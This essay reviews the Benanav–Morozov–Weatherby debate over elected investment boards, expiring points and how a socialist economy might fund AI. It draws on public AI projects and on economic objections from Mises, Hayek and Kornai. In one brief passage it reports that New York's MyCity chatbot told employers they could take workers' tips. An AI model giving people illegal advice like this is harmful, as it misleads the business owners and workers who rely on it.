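Benanav blames slow growth more than machines for the shortage of good jobs. *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (Benanav 2025), the Spanish edition of an essay for New Left Review, proposes a way of choosing investments in an economy that keeps markets but abolishes profit.

People would receive credits, partly as wages and partly as a basic income, and spend them on things like clothes and restaurant meals. Firms would pay one another in points. Nobody could exchange one currency for the other. A separate public budget would fund health care, education, housing and many other services.

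Suppose consumers spend 1 billion credits in three months, including 2 million at one bakery. Credits disappear once spent. If society has set aside 500 million points for firms that serve consumers, the bakery receives the same 0.2% share, or 1 million points, to pay for flour, rent and staff. Unused points soon expire, so the bakery can't save up for a second shop or pay an owner. Its workers run the bakery but can't sell it. Their wages come from "Technical Associations", which train workers and hire them out to firms.

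A capitalist bakery can keep what it saves by cutting costs, even if it does so by selling worse bread or speeding up the night shift. Benanav wants to remove that incentive while leaving the bakery free to change its flour supplier.

Benanav draws on a Soviet precedent, in which factories dealt with one another in roubles that existed only in the state bank's accounts, while households used cash. The barrier between the two broke down when the reforms of the late 1980s loosened financial controls, and unpaid debts and shortages followed. Benanav expects software to enforce the separation this time. That should prevent illegal conversions, but it can't stop people from trading favours, which Soviet managers were very good at. A baker could still give free cakes to a mill manager who delivers early.

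### Elected boards and a school's AI project

Under democratic control, firms would need outside approval for major investments. In the conference talk *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, Benanav (2025) suggests setting aside about 20% of society's resources for investment and dividing them among about twenty boards, one for each sector. Workers, customers and local communities would elect the board members. Experts might also have votes.

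A firm would apply to its board with an estimated cost in points and a description of the benefits, such as cleaner air or shorter shifts. The board could discard any project that cost more than another and delivered less. No formula could rank the rest, so members would vote. They could hold a run-off between incompatible projects and veto those that threatened something people cared about.

An open data system, the "Data Matrix", would record transactions and anonymize personal purchases. Anyone could use it to forecast what might happen if, say, the housing board paid for denser housing, but the forecasts would not be binding. Committees of workers, users and experts, chosen by lot, would assess how firms had performed.

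In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav applies the scheme to AI in schools. A school could use its ordinary budget to try existing AI tools at any time. But an application designed for a whole district's curriculum, with its own hardware and technicians, might require 20 million to 30 million points. If the education board has 100 million points to invest in a year, less would be left for other projects.

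Suppose the board has a budget of 100 million points. It has committed 40 million to repairs and wants to spend the rest on new classrooms for 35 million and workshops for 25 million. If the AI application costs 25 million, the board can buy it by giving up the workshops. If it costs 30 million, the board has to give up the classrooms instead.

### Morozov's objection

Benanav was responding to Morozov, who had criticised his plan in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. Morozov thinks socialists usually treat technology as a neutral tool that a better government could put to better use. But a language model already reflects its makers' decisions. For example, developers chose to present it as a conversation partner, which encourages some users to become attached to it.

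People's values also change as they use the technology. Teachers might ask the education board for software that catches AI-written essays, then find after a year of teaching with chatbots that they no longer want pupils to write that kind of essay. Morozov concludes that a society cannot settle its values first and then apply them to AI.

He also fears that Benanav's boards would steer technology without inventing anything. A board could require AI to be fair, private and energy-efficient, and people might still feel that someone had designed it "over our heads". He would prefer many different projects. For example, a city might run open models in its schools, clinics and housing offices under rules set by residents, while artists and archivists built models for endangered languages. People would learn what they wanted from AI by living with these projects, and could change or abandon them.

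The objection is strong against a board that mechanically applies a written set of values, but weaker against the boards Benanav proposes, which he says would fund a project, see what happens and change their minds. He replies that having a child or moving to another country also changes what people value, yet they still have to decide whether to do it. The uses of railways and electricity were also unclear at first.

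His main reply is that resources are scarce. Small experiments wouldn't need a board's permission, but a city's AI system needs chips, electricity and specialists that could otherwise go to another city or to renewable energy. Morozov doesn't say who would choose between these uses.

Benanav weakens his case by writing that AI agents have been "repeatedly announced but remain undelivered". By late 2026, agents were doing some paid freelance work to a professional standard. But the argument about scarcity doesn't depend on AI being disappointing, because even more people will want the same chips if AI is very useful.

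### What Morozov and Weatherby add

In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replies that Benanav was wrong to cast him as an opponent of collective control, since he had asked for experiments "at scale, with real resources". He also argues that Benanav's firms would be as preoccupied with efficiency as capitalist ones, because they would have fixed budgets and lose their independence if they managed them badly. They would have to count the cost of everything, including care. But any care home has to do this to some extent, because a nurse can't spend the same hour with two residents. A care home run on Benanav's model would at least have no owner who profited from understaffing it.

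Morozov is more convincing when he asks why anyone would fight for this system. He suspects most people would rather colonise Mars than debate which lights to turn off. He thinks capitalism now attracts people mainly by promising that they can create things. Someone who builds a program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can feel that promise coming true. A plan with so many committees needs a better reason for people to support it than the threat of climate change. Morozov admits, though, that Benanav wanted blueprints and got a "mood board". He says he has since solved many of the design puzzles but no longer thinks they matter much, so he still doesn't explain who would get the chips.

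Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, thinks both men forget where AI came from. In The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite*, he traces it to the mathematics of optimisation, which developed alongside free-market economics after the Second World War. George Dantzig devised a method for finding the best solution within a set of limits. The economist George Stigler used a similar idea to work out the cheapest adequate diet, and argued that government nutritionists were recommending far too much. Weatherby sees modern AI as part of the same project. He argues that because executives are supposed to make optimal decisions, they are the logical people for AI to replace.

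Weatherby's main example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation and failed to make a profit. Anthropic then added a second model as chief executive, which may have made things worse. Weatherby is interested in where the technology is heading and says he is "not making a policy proposal". Morozov replies that he will believe in automated chief executives when one talks Saudi Arabia's rulers into writing a billion-dollar cheque.

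Replacing executives with software wouldn't put the public in charge, either. If software costing $1 million replaced a chief executive paid $20 million, the shareholders would keep the other $19 million. Weatherby's history is more useful as a warning about the Data Matrix. He quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht as saying that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Software can show the education board that it can't afford both the classrooms and the AI application, but Benanav agrees that the members still have to decide which they want.

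### What public and cooperative AI has achieved

Morozov's projects are imaginary, but real ones exist.

| Project | Who runs it | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, a language model (2022) | More than 1,000 researchers, mostly volunteers | Time on a French supercomputer worth about €3 million | Covers 46 human languages, but soon fell far behind commercial models |
| Apertus, a language model (2025) | Swiss public universities and their computing centre | Use of a supercomputer that cost about 100 million francs | Anyone can inspect its weights, code and training data, but commercial models are more capable |
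| Transkribus, which reads old handwriting | A European cooperative with more than 200 members, many of them archives and universities | About €8 million for the EU research project behind it | Archives and historians pay to use it, and can train it on a particular hand |
| Te Hiku Media's speech recognition | A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand | NZ$13 million over seven years | About 92% accurate for the Māori language |
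| MyCity, a chatbot | New York City, using Microsoft's AI | About $600,000 | Gave businesses illegal advice |

BLOOM unsurprisingly fell behind, since its computing cost about a hundred-thousandth of what four technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Public and cooperative projects have done better where large companies had little reason to compete, as with eighteenth-century court records, whose readers few advertisers want to reach.

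Te Hiku Media comes closest to what Morozov has in mind. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech for the broadcaster. It controls the recordings and allows only uses that benefit Māori, so the community that supplied the data also decides how it is used. But Te Hiku had to win its funding from a government programme that could have paid for something else, which supports Benanav's point about scarcity.

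New York's MyCity chatbot shows that a public owner can run AI badly. The city launched it in 2023 to answer business owners' questions. The following year, journalists at The Markup found that it wrongly told employers they could take their workers' tips. The city left it online, and Mayor Mamdani said in early 2026 that he planned to shut it down. Residents had no say in the rules, so Morozov could reasonably say that this isn't what he proposed. But a city that adopted his idea would probably rely on many of the same officials and suppliers.

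None of these projects had to win a vote on an elected investment board. The nearest evidence for Benanav's boards comes from Brazil, where many cities let residents help decide how to spend public money. Sónia Gonçalves found in 2014 that these cities spent more on sanitation and health, and that fewer infants died. But residents knew they needed sewers, and they would have found it much harder to judge a proposal for an AI model that nobody had used yet.

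### How a board would know what to fund

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't plan rationally. If it owned all the steel and machinery, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no real prices. Planners then couldn't tell whether steel was worth more in a railway or a hospital. Otto Neurath, on whom Benanav draws heavily, thought no single number could settle such a choice anyway. Friedrich Hayek later added that much useful knowledge never reaches a planner, such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty boats.

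Many socialists defend economic planning by arguing that large companies already plan on an enormous scale. Grace Blakeley, a left-wing writer cited by MR Online, argues that market forces don't operate inside a firm. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski made a similar case in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). But Walmart knows what its suppliers and competitors charge, and it loses customers if it plans badly.

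Benanav avoids the simplest version of Mises's objection because his firms would buy from one another at prices in points. If rye became scarce, its price would rise and the bakery could bake with more wheat. His system would have more trouble giving firms and boards good reasons to spend carefully.

Expiring points encourage firms to spend on almost anything before the deadline. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that American federal agencies, which usually lose money they don't spend, bought nearly five times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that the IT projects they started that week were of lower quality. Benanav's boards would have the same problem, because he wants them to spend their full allocation in every cycle. Allowing firms and boards to carry over a small share would help without letting anyone build a fortune.

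Firms might also be careless because they expect to be rescued. A failing firm would enter a form of receivership meant to rehabilitate it, and would close only if recovery proved impossible. This would be easier on workers than bankruptcy, but the Hungarian economist János Kornai showed how expecting a state rescue led socialist firms to overspend.

Applicants would also know more about their projects than the board would. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects in 2011 and found that they went over budget by 27% on average. One in six went over by an average of 200%. An average overrun would raise the cost of a 25-million-point school application to about 32 million points, and a 200% overrun would raise it to 75 million, three-quarters of the board's annual budget. Benanav relies on the board's staff to check estimates and on firms to protect their reputations.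 The board would be safer if it also paid in stages and was willing to stop projects halfway. Private investors misjudge projects too, but they have more reason to stop because they are losing their own money.

A single board for each sector could also block unusual ideas. Suppose an inventor has a one-in-ten chance of convincing any particular investor. If she can approach 20 who judge independently, she has an 88% chance of convincing at least one. With a single board, her chance is 10% until the next round. Investors often copy one another, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favours having several sources of money.

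This is a more practical version of an argument Morozov takes from the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who wrote in 1991 that even an all-knowing planner couldn't use ideas nobody had thought of yet. Benanav partly answers this argument. His boards would reserve some points for new firms, and every citizen would get an equal budget of "free points" to give to civic and cultural groups. Morozov's archivists could raise money that way without asking a board.

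A board could also award small grants by lottery among applicants who met basic standards. New Zealand's Health Research Council has funded some unconventional research this way since 2013. If the education board set aside 5 million of its 100 million points, it could fund 50 experiments at 100,000 points each. Schools could try ideas they couldn't yet justify, as Morozov wants, and the board would still decide which to expand.

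### Existing owners and rival states

Morozov complained that Benanav had said almost nothing about how to reach such a system. Benanav takes up the question in *Beyond capitalism* (2026), a report published that May by the British research group Autonomy. It proposes a sequence of major reforms, each of which would shift the balance of power and make the next one possible.

Any such sequence is difficult to carry out because owners can see it coming. A company that expects to lose control of its profits in ten years has good reason to pay them out now instead of building a factory, and it has those ten years to campaign against the government.

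In 1976 Sweden's largest union federation backed a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner to make companies issue union-controlled funds new shares worth 20% of their profits each year. At a 10% rate of profit, the funds would have needed about 35 years to own half of a company. Business owners organised against the plan, the Social Democrats passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s. Sanders's one-time tax, paid in shares, would avoid the long wait, but companies would fight it at least as hard.

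Morozov's projects could start much sooner, because a city can set one up without changing who owns Google. He doesn't explain how they would grow large enough to compete with Google. He attributes the company's rise partly to American control over communications infrastructure, an advantage no city can reproduce. A city's model would probably run on Nvidia chips in a data centre owned by Amazon or Microsoft.

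Competition between countries makes both plans harder. Benanav lists it in his Ideas Letter rebuttal among the forces that now determine investment, but neither he nor Morozov explains in their exchange how one country could escape it. Nvidia wouldn't accept points as payment for its chips, so a country using Benanav's system would have to earn dollars by exporting goods. Its exporters would compete with foreign firms that face more pressure to cut costs. The US government could also block the chip sales, as it did for a time with Nvidia's H20 chips for China.

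A country may be able to fall behind in civilian uses of technology without serious harm. Switzerland doesn't seem to have suffered much from releasing Apertus almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. A defence ministry would be far less willing to wait three years for a weapon that a rival already had, and its government might overrule the boards to get one.
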